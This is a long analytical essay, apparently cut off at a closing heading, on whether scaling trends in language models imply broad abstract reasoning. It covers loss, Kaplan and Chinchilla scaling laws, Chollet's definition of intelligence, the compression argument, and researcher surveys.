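# Whether scaling trends imply that language models will reach broad abstract reasoning

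## What is being extrapolated, and to what?

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. These models, which underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have improved steadily as developers have made them larger and trained them on more text with more computing power. Some researchers and company leaders extrapolate from this trend and conclude that the models will eventually reason abstractly about any subject. Gwern Branwen gave an early version of this idea in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay about GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020. On this view, networks that absorb more data and computation generalize better and show new abilities. Skeptics reply that such improvement usually levels off, and that skill at predicting text may never turn into general reasoning, however large the network.

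### Training a language model

Three quantities describe the size of a training run, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines them in the usual way. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network. D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) that the network processes in training. C is the training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in the run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).

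A rule of thumb relates training compute (C) to the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D): C ≈ 6ND. Each token takes about two operations per parameter in the forward pass, which produces a prediction, and about four in the backward pass, which computes the corrections to the parameters. Chinchilla, the model introduced in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, so its training took roughly 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these figures, is Grok 4's, which took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 850 times as much as Chinchilla's.

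Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point in a huge body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Nobody has to label the text, because the next token is the correct answer. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In mathematics and coding, the scorer can be a simple program that returns plus one for a correct answer and minus one for a wrong one.

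A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained by reinforcement learning to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Writing those steps uses inference compute, the computing power a trained model uses to answer a question. A developer can therefore improve answers by using more compute once, during training, or each time the model answers a question.

### What loss measures

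The standard measure of pretraining is loss, also known as log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, calculates it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to each correct next token, then averaging the results. Suppose the text is "The kettle is boiling", each word is one token, and a model gave the correct tokens these invented probabilities.

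| Correct token | Probability p | −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| kettle | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| is | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| boiling | 0.40 | 0.92 |

The last column adds up to 7.82, and dividing by four gives a loss of 1.96. A lower loss is better, but the loss can't reach zero on real text, because that would require complete certainty about every token. Nobody could know from "The" alone that "kettle" would follow.

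Doubling the probability of "boiling", from 0.40 to 0.80, would cut the loss by 0.17. So would doubling the probability of "is", which takes only a little grammar to predict. Loss is an average over all such gains, so we can't tell from a fall in loss which kind of prediction improved. Raschka similarly notes that log-perplexity measures next-token prediction, not success at tasks, but finds it striking how well the two correlate in practice.

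### Three curves and two horizontal axes

Discussions of AI progress mix up three shapes.

- A **power law** has the form y = a·x^(−b). Every doubling of x multiplies y by the same factor, 2^(−b).
- An **exponential** has the form y = a·e^(kt). Every equal period of time multiplies y by the same factor.
- A **logistic curve** has the form y = K/(1 + e^(−k(t−t₀))). It rises towards a ceiling K, and at time t₀, its inflection point, it stands halfway up and growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down.

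The table uses a = 4 and b = 0.1 for the power law. The exponential starts from a = 1 and doubles every period (k = 0.693), and the logistic curve has the same k, a ceiling of 256 and its inflection point at t₀ = 8.

| x or t | Power law | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3.73 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 3.48 | 16 | 15.1 |
| 6 | 3.34 | 64 | 51.2 |
| 8 | 3.25 | 256 | 128.0 |
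| 10 | 3.18 | 1,024 | 204.8 |
| 12 | 3.12 | 4,096 | 240.9 |

The exponential and the logistic are hard to tell apart up to t = 4 but differ greatly by t = 12. Under the power law, y falls by 0.27 as x goes from 1 to 2, by 0.25 from 2 to 4, and by 0.23 from 4 to 8. Improvement continues, but each step requires about twice as much added input as the one before and lowers y slightly less.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained many networks of different sizes and found that loss fell as a power law in each of parameters, data and compute, as long as the other two weren't limiting the model. Doubling the parameters reduced the loss by about 5%. The word "law" is a bit strong for this. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* describes scaling laws as a numerical regression of test loss on computing resources, meaning a curve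 fitted to past training runs.

A scaling law does not include time as a variable, whereas "exponential progress" is a claim about change over time. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year, doubling every 5.2 months. This growth is exponential in time, but the figure measures how much compute developers used, not how capable the resulting models were.

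People often confuse the scaling law with the trend in loss over time. If compute grows as x = x₀·e^(gt), the power law gives y = a·x₀^(−b)·e^(−bgt), so loss falls exponentially with time, but at the rate bg, much slower than compute's growth rate g. With the table's b = 0.1 and compute growing fivefold a year, loss would fall by about 15% a year. If developers stopped increasing their budgets, the chart of loss against date would go flat, but the scaling law would still hold. Conversely, the law could bend while loss kept falling over time because somebody found a better training method.

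For example, a chart that OpenAI published in 2026 plots the loss of the company's pretrained models on code kept out of their training, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased model, against the date. Raschka takes it as evidence that pretraining has not plateaued, which seems right. But the chart doesn't show how much extra compute each improvement took, and Raschka would like to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

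Even prominent optimists do not always claim that intelligence grows exponentially. In *Three Observations*, published in February 2025 when he was running OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. The logarithm of an exponentially growing quantity grows linearly, so on his account exponentially growing spending produces linear gains in intelligence. He thought the economic value of those gains grew faster than exponentially, so he saw no reason for exponentially rising investment to stop in the near future.

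The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's composite of many benchmark scores, also rises in a straight line at the frontier, by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived. We can't judge from the slope alone whether 14 points is a lot, because that depends on how much capability a point represents.

### What would count as broad abstract reasoning

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) explains why high scores on hard tests don't establish that a machine can reason. Among people, skill at chess is decent evidence of intelligence, because nobody is born knowing chess and a strong player must have used some general ability to learn it. The same inference fails for machines. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but neither the program nor the knowledge of how to build it carried over to anything except similar board games.

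Chollet argues that developers can "buy" skill by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying unlimited training data. His extreme example is a lookup table that finds the stored situation closest to each new one and returns the stored response. With enough stored examples, it could play any video game well, but it would be no better at learning the next game. OpenAI Five, a real example from 2019, beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years of practice. Once the public could play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

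Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills over some range of tasks. Leaving out his weighting over possible courses of training, each task in the range contributes

value × skill required × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over the tasks. Priors are the part of the solution that the system already contains at the start. Experience is the relevant new information that it receives while learning. Generalization difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much one would have to add to the simplest program that fits the training cases to get one that also handles the test cases.

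Chollet illustrates the last term with a small example. A learner sees two labeled points on a line, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). The simplest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is also true. A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task of difficulty 0.6, both starting with priors of 0.2, but one needs experience of 0.4 and the other needs 1.0. Ignoring the value and skill terms, which are the same for both, the first gets 0.6/(0.2 + 0.4) = 1 and the second gets 0.6/(0.2 + 1.0) = 0.5, although both would get the same test score. Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because they depend on the length of the shortest possible program, so the definition serves mainly as a guide to building tests. Chollet built one such test,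 the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC).

Under this definition, a language model trained on trillions of tokens could still score well if it solved a truly new kind of problem from a handful of examples, because only information relevant to the task counts as priors or experience. But it is hard to know whether a problem is new to the model. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that pretraining data now often amounts to a considerable share of the internet and that companies frequently do not disclose their sources, so test questions may well be in the data. Even a test with no leaked questions covers only subjects its designers thought of, and once it is public, developers can train for it.

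One of the two speakers in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that intelligence reduces to efficiency at acquiring skills, as Chollet defines it, but accepts that such efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence. Chollet allows that other definitions may be valid for other purposes, and he agrees that task performance is the right measure when the task is the whole goal. For someone who only wants a proof or a working program, how much training went into the system hardly matters. But task performance is the wrong measure for predicting that a model will reason well about *any* subject, because that prediction covers subjects for which nobody has prepared the model.

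So the ability we are extrapolating to needs a definition closer to Chollet's. Broad abstract reasoning means finding the rule behind an unfamiliar problem from a few examples and applying it, in many subjects, including ones the system wasn't trained on. On Chollet's scale of generalization, this is well above "local" generalization, which covers new cases of a familiar task, and approaches "extreme" generalization, where new tasks share only abstract features with old ones. He uses human ability as the reference point and doesn't require competence at every conceivable problem, since people lack that too.

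### The extrapolation as four claims

With these terms in place, the argument from past trends to broad abstract reasoning comes apart into four claims:

1. Inputs (parameters, data and compute) will keep growing.
2. Loss will keep falling as inputs grow.
3. Lower loss will bring better performance on reasoning tasks.
4. Better performance on those tasks will amount to broad abstract reasoning.

Each of the four can fail while the other three hold. For example, money, chips or text could run short, which would stop the first without changing the scaling laws.

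The second would fail if inputs kept growing but the loss curve still bent. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of bending at the top of their range, but their largest models had about 1.5 billion parameters, compared with Chinchilla's 70 billion. They also expected the curve to flatten before loss reached zero.

The third claim is open to doubt because the remaining gains in prediction might come from words like "is" rather than from anything that takes reasoning. Kaplan and colleagues open their paper by remarking that the vast majority of reasoning tasks can be expressed and evaluated in language. This means such tasks can be given to a language model, but it doesn't show that a model with lower loss will solve them.

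The fourth claim fails if scores rise because developers trained on problems like the tested ones, while ability on other problems does not improve. It is also the only one of the four that depends on how reasoning is defined. High test scores are enough to establish it if reasoning just means scoring well, but Chollet's definition requires checking performance on unfamiliar problems.

The argument needs all four claims, so it is less likely to be true than any one of them. If the first claim has an 80% chance of being true, and each later claim has an 80% chance if the earlier ones are true, then the chance that all four are true is about 41%.

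That figure applies to the chain, not the conclusion, because language models could reach broad abstract reasoning even if the second claim were false. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers directly, so it can improve reasoning without lowering pretraining loss. Van Duijn and colleagues treat it as an open question whether pretraining or the later stages matter more.

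## Why would better text prediction produce abstract reasoning, and why might it not?

The third claim is that lower loss brings better reasoning. The main reason to expect this of a language model is an argument about compression. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, summarized its premise in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026. He wrote that the many techniques of modern AI mostly use intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor on a very large amount of data (Pachocki, 2026).

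### The compression argument

A sender and receiver can use a predictor to compress a file if both run the same model. The sender transmits only what the receiver needs to pick out the correct next token. Arithmetic coding, a standard method, does this in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave that token. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a token with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. The average number of bits per token is the model's loss, converted from natural logarithms to bits (one bit is 0.69 natural units), so a model with lower loss makes smaller files. *tufazip* (He, 2026) shrank a billion bytes of Wikipedia to about 105 million with a network that kept learning as it worked through the file. The decompressor repeats the same learning, so the file doesn't have to contain the trained network.

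*The Scaling Hypothesis* describes what a model learns as its loss falls. Gwern's figures are rough and are in bits per character, not per token.

| What the model has picked up | Bits per character |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| Frequencies of letters and spaces | about 5 |
| Words, punctuation, plurals | 3–4 |
| Which words tend to occur together | just under 3 |
| Word order, so that sentences start to make sense | about 2 |
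| Pronouns, genre, a few human-sounding sentences in a row | 1–2 |
| (Human readers guessing the next character) | about 0.7 |

The argument then runs as follows:

1. People write down the results of their reasoning, so some words in a text follow from earlier ones by an inference.
2. A model first learns what is cheap to learn, such as spelling, grammar and common facts.
3. The errors that remain, and that a better model could still avoid, lie increasingly where the next word depends on an inference.
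4. Training keeps adjusting the network to reduce those errors, so it favors any internal machinery that performs the inference.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has often used the example of a detective novel. Suppose the novel has 100,000 tokens and six suspects, and near the end the detective says "The murderer is", followed by a name. A model that has learned English and the list of suspects but can't use the clues assigns each suspect a probability of 1/6, so its loss on the name is 1.79. A model that can infer the murderer from the clues might assign the right name a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.11. Better grammar wouldn't produce this improvement, because all six names are grammatical.

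The last line of a proof is a poor example of text that takes reasoning to predict, because it usually repeats the theorem stated at the top and a model can copy it. Predicting the lines in the middle does take reasoning, since each has to follow from the ones before.

Step 4 needs some defense, since a network could also lower its loss by memorizing. Gwern answers with the example of arithmetic. A network can probably store tens of thousands of worked additions in the space that a general procedure for adding would take, so early in training it does better by memorizing. But there are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers and about 8 × 10^19 pairs of ten-digit numbers, and the same procedure works for all of them. With enough varied examples, the most compact way to predict the sums is to learn that procedure. Gwern expects that a model trained on many slightly different procedures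 will similarly do best by learning how to pick up a new one from the text it is given.

Gwern did not find this argument persuasive before GPT-3. A model with low enough loss would have to reason, but a real training run might never reach that loss. It might take more text than exists, or the network might use all its capacity to store more and more facts. Gwern's view changed because GPT-3 could do new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, which is experimental evidence rather than an argument from information theory.

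People often cite this argument alongside a historical one from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that, over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use ever more computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge of the subject. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first built in what they thought they knew about the problem. That helped for a while, but progress stalled, and search or learning on a much larger scale overtook these methods. If the pattern holds for reasoning, researchers don't need to design a reasoning module.

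"The Bitter Lesson" supports text prediction less strongly than people sometimes assume. Deep Blue searched for winning moves, and the Go programs learned by playing against themselves, so both could be scored directly on what their designers wanted, which was winning. A language model in pretraining is scored only on how well it predicts what people wrote. Sutton also ends by asking for systems that can discover as people do, rather than ones that contain what people have already discovered, and a model trained on written records of those discoveries could easily be the second kind.

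### From loss to a judge who can't tell the difference

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) tried to estimate how low the loss would have to be, using a method that Epoch AI calls the direct approach. They asked how much of a model's output an expert would have to read to reliably tell it from human work.

Loss has two parts. One is E, the entropy of human text, which no predictor can get below. The other is the excess, L − E, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. Imagine an ideal judge who knows both sets of probabilities, starts at even odds between "human" and "model", and updates after every token. If the text is human, each token moves the logarithm of the odds by L − E on average. A judge who stops at 90% confidence therefore needs about

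k ≈ s × 1.76 / (L − E)

tokens. The 1.76 comes from the 90% threshold, and s is a slowdown factor, the number of times more text a human judge needs than the ideal one. With an invented excess of 0.1, the ideal judge needs about 18 tokens and a human who is 50 times slower needs about 880, or a page or two. Halving the excess doubles the length.

A scaling law predicts the loss L from parameters and data, so it also predicts how much compute a model would need to pass for human over a text as long as a tweet, a scientific paper or a book. Barnett and Besiroglu guessed that economically transformative AI would have to pass for human over about 3,100 to 142,000 tokens, and that a human judge would need about 10 to 289 times as much text as an ideal judge to spot the model. Each range covers only the middle 70% of their probability, and the ranges are wide enough to make the resulting compute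 estimate very uncertain. Some of the probability fell on amounts of compute that developers had already used by 2023, so they had to correct for the fact that no such AI had appeared.

The method's central assumption is that a model nobody can distinguish from a competent person is at least as competent as that person. For example, if a grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell a chess model's play from another grandmaster's, the model must play at about grandmaster level, because few games last that long. The reverse doesn't hold, since a program can be excellent at Go and play nothing like a human. The method therefore gives only an upper bound on the compute required, and only if the fitted scaling law holds far beyond the range in which anyone has checked it.

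I think the constant slowdown factor is the weakest part when the question is about reasoning. In a mystery novel, a human judge will overlook thousands of slightly unusual word choices but will immediately notice if the detective accuses someone who died in chapter two. Both kinds of error add to the excess loss, L − E, so a model could have a small excess loss and a long predicted k and still fail wherever the text requires a hard inference.

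### Loss as a count of skills

Another group of theories breaks the average loss into parts. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud et al., 2023) assumes that a network learns separate skills, each of which lowers the loss only on the tokens it helps predict. It also assumes that the network learns the most frequently useful skills first, and that the k-th skill is useful with a frequency proportional to k^−(1+α). The excess loss left after learning n skills then follows a power law, roughly proportional to n^−α. If α is 0.1, learning ten times as many skills lowers the excess loss by only 21%.

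"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" describes an experiment in which a network was trained on an artificial task made of many small puzzles, some much more common than others. The network learned each puzzle quite suddenly, starting with the common ones, but the average loss across all the puzzles fell smoothly. So a smooth loss curve is compatible with abilities that arrive abruptly, and a small fall in loss can accompany many new skills.

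Whether this theory supports the case for abstract reasoning depends on whether abstract reasoning is one skill or many. If finding a rule from a few examples is a single skill that is useful almost everywhere, a network should learn it fairly early. If it is thousands of narrow skills, each useful in one area of mathematics or law, most of them come up rarely, so a network would learn them late, and each would take more data than the last. The theory doesn't settle which is true, because it takes the list of skills and their frequencies as given.

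In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) examine how models become able to combine skills. They assume that each passage of text uses a few skills drawn at random from a long list, and that excess loss shows up as wrong answers to comprehension questions about the passages. Under those assumptions, a model whose excess loss falls by a factor of k becomes as good at combinations of k skills as it was at single skills.

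A model can't have seen most combinations of skills in training. A list of 1,000 skills contains about 8 trillion different sets of five, and Chinchilla's training data had only 1.4 trillion tokens. A model that handles most sets of five must therefore be combining skills in ways its training text never showed. That would be real generalization, but only over skills already on the list. The theory doesn't cover problems that require a new concept, or text in which skills don't mix at random. If writers nearly always pair algebra with physics and almost never with contract law, good average performance is weak evidence that a model can apply algebra to contracts.

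### Hard inferences barely move the average

Gwern's pronoun example also works against the compression argument. A model that guesses at random between "he" and "she" after the name Janelle adds one bit of loss to a 73-character sentence, or less than 0.02 bits per character. Contradictions that span several sentences, such as a dead character who speaks again, add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. In the detective novel, solving the murder reduces the loss by 1.69 nats over the whole book, or 0.000017 per token, which is less than the reduction from doubling the probability of any three ordinary words.

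*larger language models may disappoint you* considers an extreme case of this, in which most of the abilities people want from general AI appear only with the last tiny reduction in loss toward the entropy of text. That reduction would be so small that researchers would need vastly larger test sets to distinguish it from noise. The scaling laws could then all hold and still be useless, because no affordable increase in model size would achieve it.

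Hard inferences make up a small part of the average loss, but they can still affect training for two reasons. First, training makes larger corrections on tokens the model predicts poorly. When a network gives the correct token probability p, the correction to that token's score is proportional to 1 − p. A word predicted at 0.99 produces a correction of 0.01, while the murderer's name at 1/6 produces 0.83. Second, rare inferences are numerous in absolute terms. If one token in 100,000 depends on an inference like the detective's, Chinchilla's training data contained 14 million such tokens.

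These replies show that there is a signal to learn from, but not how much compute it takes to learn from it, and no theory has so far predicted the amount. Gwern asked in 2020 whether anyone had predicted quantitatively where GPT-3's abilities would appear, and knew of no one. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, made much the same complaint about OpenAI's loss chart.

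We also cannot settle the question by waiting for models in the table above to reach the human figure of 0.7. He's Wikipedia compressor uses about 0.84 bits per character, counting its own code and starting weights, but its network has only 163 million parameters and its reasoning is not close to human. The two figures are not comparable because the Wikipedia file it compresses is full of repetitive markup, which is much easier to predict than prose. In general, a loss figure is informative only when compared with others for the same text.

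### Storing more patterns

Another objection is that loss will fall a long way, but not because models learn to reason. Chollet's lookup table is the extreme case. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argued in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) that neural networks do well between examples they have seen but badly outside them, and that reliable abstraction needs explicit operations on symbols. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues described a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of language according to how they usually combine, without reference to meaning.

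A model could get better at predicting the murderer's name in a detective novel without deducing anything from the clues. Readers of the genre know that the murderer is rarely the first suspect and is often someone helpful and overlooked. A model that had learned only these patterns might raise the probability it assigns to the right name from 1/6 to 1/3, which would reduce its loss by 0.69 of the possible 1.69 units.

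The standard reply uses addition as an example, and I think it defeats the strong version of the objection. A model can't store every sum or every combination of skills, so if it gets most of them right, it must have learned something more compact than a table. A weaker version of the objection is harder to answer. Many sets of partial rules could handle nearly all the cases in the training text without amounting to a general rule. One such set for addition might work only up to eight digits, because people seldom write out longer sums. A model that learned it would have almost as low a loss as one that learned the true rule, but it would fail on unfamiliar problems, which are the ones that test broad abstract reasoning.

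The compression argument is better at explaining why a model reasons about common things than why it would reason about any subject. Finding out whether a model has learned a general rule or a patchwork of special cases requires testing it on problems unlike those in its training text. Measuring loss on ordinary text can't replace those tests.

### Would imitation stop at the human level?

A perfect predictor of human text would also predict human mistakes. If asked to continue a weak student's essay, it should write a weak continuation. This limit is inherent in the direct approach, because passing for a grandmaster shows only that a model plays like one.

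Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. For example, the internet probably contains a list of products of two large primes, each followed by its factors. Whoever made the list chose the primes first and multiplied them, which is easy. A model that reads from left to right gets the product first and would have to factor it to predict the primes. Similarly, scientists writing the results section of a paper only have to report what happened, while a model has to infer it from the methods.

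*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Pass, 2026) makes the point about reading order more exact. It proves that next-token predictors are equivalent, up to a gap of 2, to compressors that preserve the ordering of their inputs. The equivalence fails for compressors in general if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse, as multiplying primes appears to be. A compressor that can see the whole list can store the primes and recompute the product, which a next-token predictor cannot do. This slightly qualifies Pachocki's "equivalently" and also shows that predicting a text can require more ability than writing it.

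But a model won't necessarily learn an ability just because it would help predict text. No language model will learn to factor large numbers from a few lists of numbers and their factors. There is better evidence that models can modestly outperform the people whose data they learn from. *Transcendence* (Zhang et al., 2024) reports that a network trained to predict moves in chess games could sometimes play better than every player in its training data when it was made to choose its most probable moves. Different players make different mistakes, so the most probable move is a kind of majority vote. This doesn't help where the majority is wrong or where nobody has played the position. Going well beyond human work probably requires some signal other than human text, such as the rewards in reinforcement learning.

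Such later training also weakens the link between loss and reasoning in another way. Lower loss may help reasoning, but it clearly isn't the only thing that does. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning stage at all. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much this leaves out for reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Among those with equal pretraining loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index still rose about half as fast as they did at the frontier of such models.

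### What researchers have said

Skeptics often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), in which 76% of respondents said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield artificial general intelligence (AGI). The survey accompanied a report by 24 researchers on the future of the field. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, it had 475 respondents, 67% of them from academia and 19% from companies.

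The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* presents the survey result as skepticism about language models, but the question covered every current approach. It is also unclear what counts as scaling up an approach. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) notes that since GPT-3 the focus of scaling has shifted from parameters to compute to data, and then to reinforcement learning and the length of a model's written reasoning. A respondent who thought only of larger pretraining runs could answer "unlikely" and still expect today's mixture of methods to succeed.

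AGI is also a broader target than abstract reasoning. The Decoder's summary of the panel's list of shortcomings includes long-term planning, continual learning, memory of particular events, causal reasoning and interaction with the physical world. A system could lack several of these and still be good at finding rules in unfamiliar problems. I think the 76% suggests that the compression argument had not convinced most of these researchers by early 2025, when reasoning models were only months old, but it isn't much evidence about whether the argument is correct.

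A newer assessment came from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that commissions a report from a panel of experts every five years. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired the latest 12-member panel, which reported on November 10, 2026. The panel credits scaling with the main advances in generative AI since 2021 but finds that the approach is now meeting limits of data and compute (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). It says that new, high-quality data is getting scarce and that compute for frontier models costs too much (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*). The panel expects smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time spent reasoning to drive the next phase.

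Those reasons concern the first claim, that inputs will keep growing, not whether lower loss produces reasoning. They also fit poorly with OpenAI's loss measurements. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years. The phrase "running out of road" comes from the headline, and the panel's own forecast is more open-ended. The panel says that few people predicted where AI would be today, and that if the current pace continues, the next five years should surprise us just as much.

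## Does prediction still improve as compute, data and parameters grow?

The second claim in the chain is that loss keeps falling as compute, data and parameters grow. Kaplan and colleagues published the first widely used estimates of this relationship in 2020. In their experiments, loss was proportional to N^−0.076 when only the number of parameters (N) was limited, to D^−0.095 when only the amount of data (D) was, and to roughly C^−0.05 when they allocated compute (C) efficiently. Ten times the compute therefore cut loss by about 11%.

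Kaplan's team also advised developers to use most of any extra compute to make models larger. With ten times the compute, a model should have more than five times as many parameters but be trained on only about twice as much text. The advice turned out to be bad because, as van Duijn and colleagues explain, the team had extrapolated from the early part of training runs rather than from runs trained to convergence. This made large models trained for few steps look better than they were. OpenAI's GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher ended up with only one or two training tokens per parameter.

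### The Chinchilla formula

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected the advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They fitted one formula to the final losses of more than 400 models:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E, estimated at 1.69, is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited text. The second term is the loss added by the network's finite size, with A = 406.4 and α = 0.34. The third is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text, with B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. The excess loss is the sum of the last two terms.

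Gopher and Chinchilla used nearly the same compute, so they show how the terms trade off.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Penalty for finite size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Penalty for finite data | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

By this formula, limited training data raised Gopher's loss slightly more than limited size and limited data together raised Chinchilla's. Even an infinitely large network would therefore have had a higher loss than Chinchilla if it had been trained on only Gopher's 300 billion tokens.

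To find the best split for a given budget, substitute D = C/(6N) into the formula. A larger N now shrinks the size penalty but raises the data penalty, because the same compute covers less text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) goes through the algebra. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

and solving for N and D gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β)).

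With the published constants, the exponents are 0.45 for parameters and 0.55 for data, so the two should grow at roughly the same pace. With these exponents, both penalties in the formula shrink as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), where αβ/(α+β) is 0.34 × 0.28/0.62, or 0.154. Halving the excess loss therefore takes 2^(1/0.154), or about 90 times as much compute.

### How solid are the constants?

The fit gave 40 billion parameters as the best model size for Gopher's compute budget, while the other two methods that Hoffmann and colleagues tried gave sizes closer to the 70 billion they used. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI recovered the data points from one of the paper's charts, fitted the formula again and got noticeably different constants. They also calculated that confidence intervals as narrow as the published ones would have required more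 than 600,000 training runs, when Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500. Hoffmann's team traced the problem to a fitting routine that had stopped too early.

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) had already fitted the formula to the same team's results on C4, another collection of web text, requiring the two exponents to be equal. Under this fit, the best model for Gopher's compute budget has 70.0 billion parameters and is trained on 1.37 trillion tokens, almost exactly the same as Chinchilla.

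| Fit | E | α | β | Compute exponent | Compute needed to halve excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.154 | about 90× |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.178 | about 50× |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 1.87 | 0.353 | 0.353 | 0.176 | about 50× |

The revised exponents imply better returns to compute but less room for improvement. Chinchilla's loss is 0.25 above the estimated minimum with the original constants and 0.16 above it with Epoch AI's. Both versions fit the same training runs well, but they give different minimums, so it is unclear how far prediction can improve.

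Predicting the loss of larger runs is harder still. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tests this on the Chinchilla data. The formula fits well when it is fitted to all the runs, including the largest. It does worse when it is fitted only to low-compute runs and used to predict runs with up to 50 times the compute, and its errors grow as the gap in compute widens. Grok 4 used about 850 times Chinchilla's compute, so forecasting its loss from the Chinchilla runs would require extrapolating much further than that test did.

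Developers also depart from the best split between parameters and data on purpose, because a smaller network is cheaper to run after training. The popular rule of 20 tokens per parameter minimizes loss for a fixed *training* budget, as van Duijn and colleagues stress. According to Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), frontier models are now trained on up to 100 times as much text per parameter as the rule suggests. Under the fit with equal exponents, a model with a tenth of the ideal number of parameters and ten times the text would use the same compute and have about 35% more excess loss. So a company's model can have a loss well above the minimum achievable with its training budget, and a change in how developers split compute can change the loss even if the underlying law stays the same.

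### The scaling paradox

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, pointed out in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that the scaling laws behind so much investment show very poor returns. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.05, halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times. Chinchilla's much smaller factors of 50 or 90 are for halving only the excess loss, the part above the floor. Halving Chinchilla's *whole* loss is impossible under any of the fits in the table, because the result would be far below the floor.

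Even a factor of 50 is bad by ordinary standards. Pollsters can halve a survey's sampling error by questioning four times as many people, and people already complain that this is expensive. Ord asks how AI could have improved so quickly when the returns to its main input were so small.

The usual reply is that compute grew fast enough to make them possible. At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI has measured at the frontier, a factor of 50 takes about 2.4 years and a factor of 90 about 2.8. Better methods shorten those periods, since a technique that reaches the same loss with half the compute has the same effect as doubling compute. This explains past progress, but Ord's point about how much compute each improvement requires still stands. If compute grew only 50% a year, a factor of 50 would take nearly ten years, even under the same scaling law.

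Whether the returns are poor also depends on how much a lower loss matters. Under the direct approach from the previous section, halving the excess loss doubles the amount of text a judge must read to tell a model from a person. If compute grows fivefold a year, that length would rise by about 30% a year, which is respectable but much slower than the growth in spending.

### The loss curves of 2026

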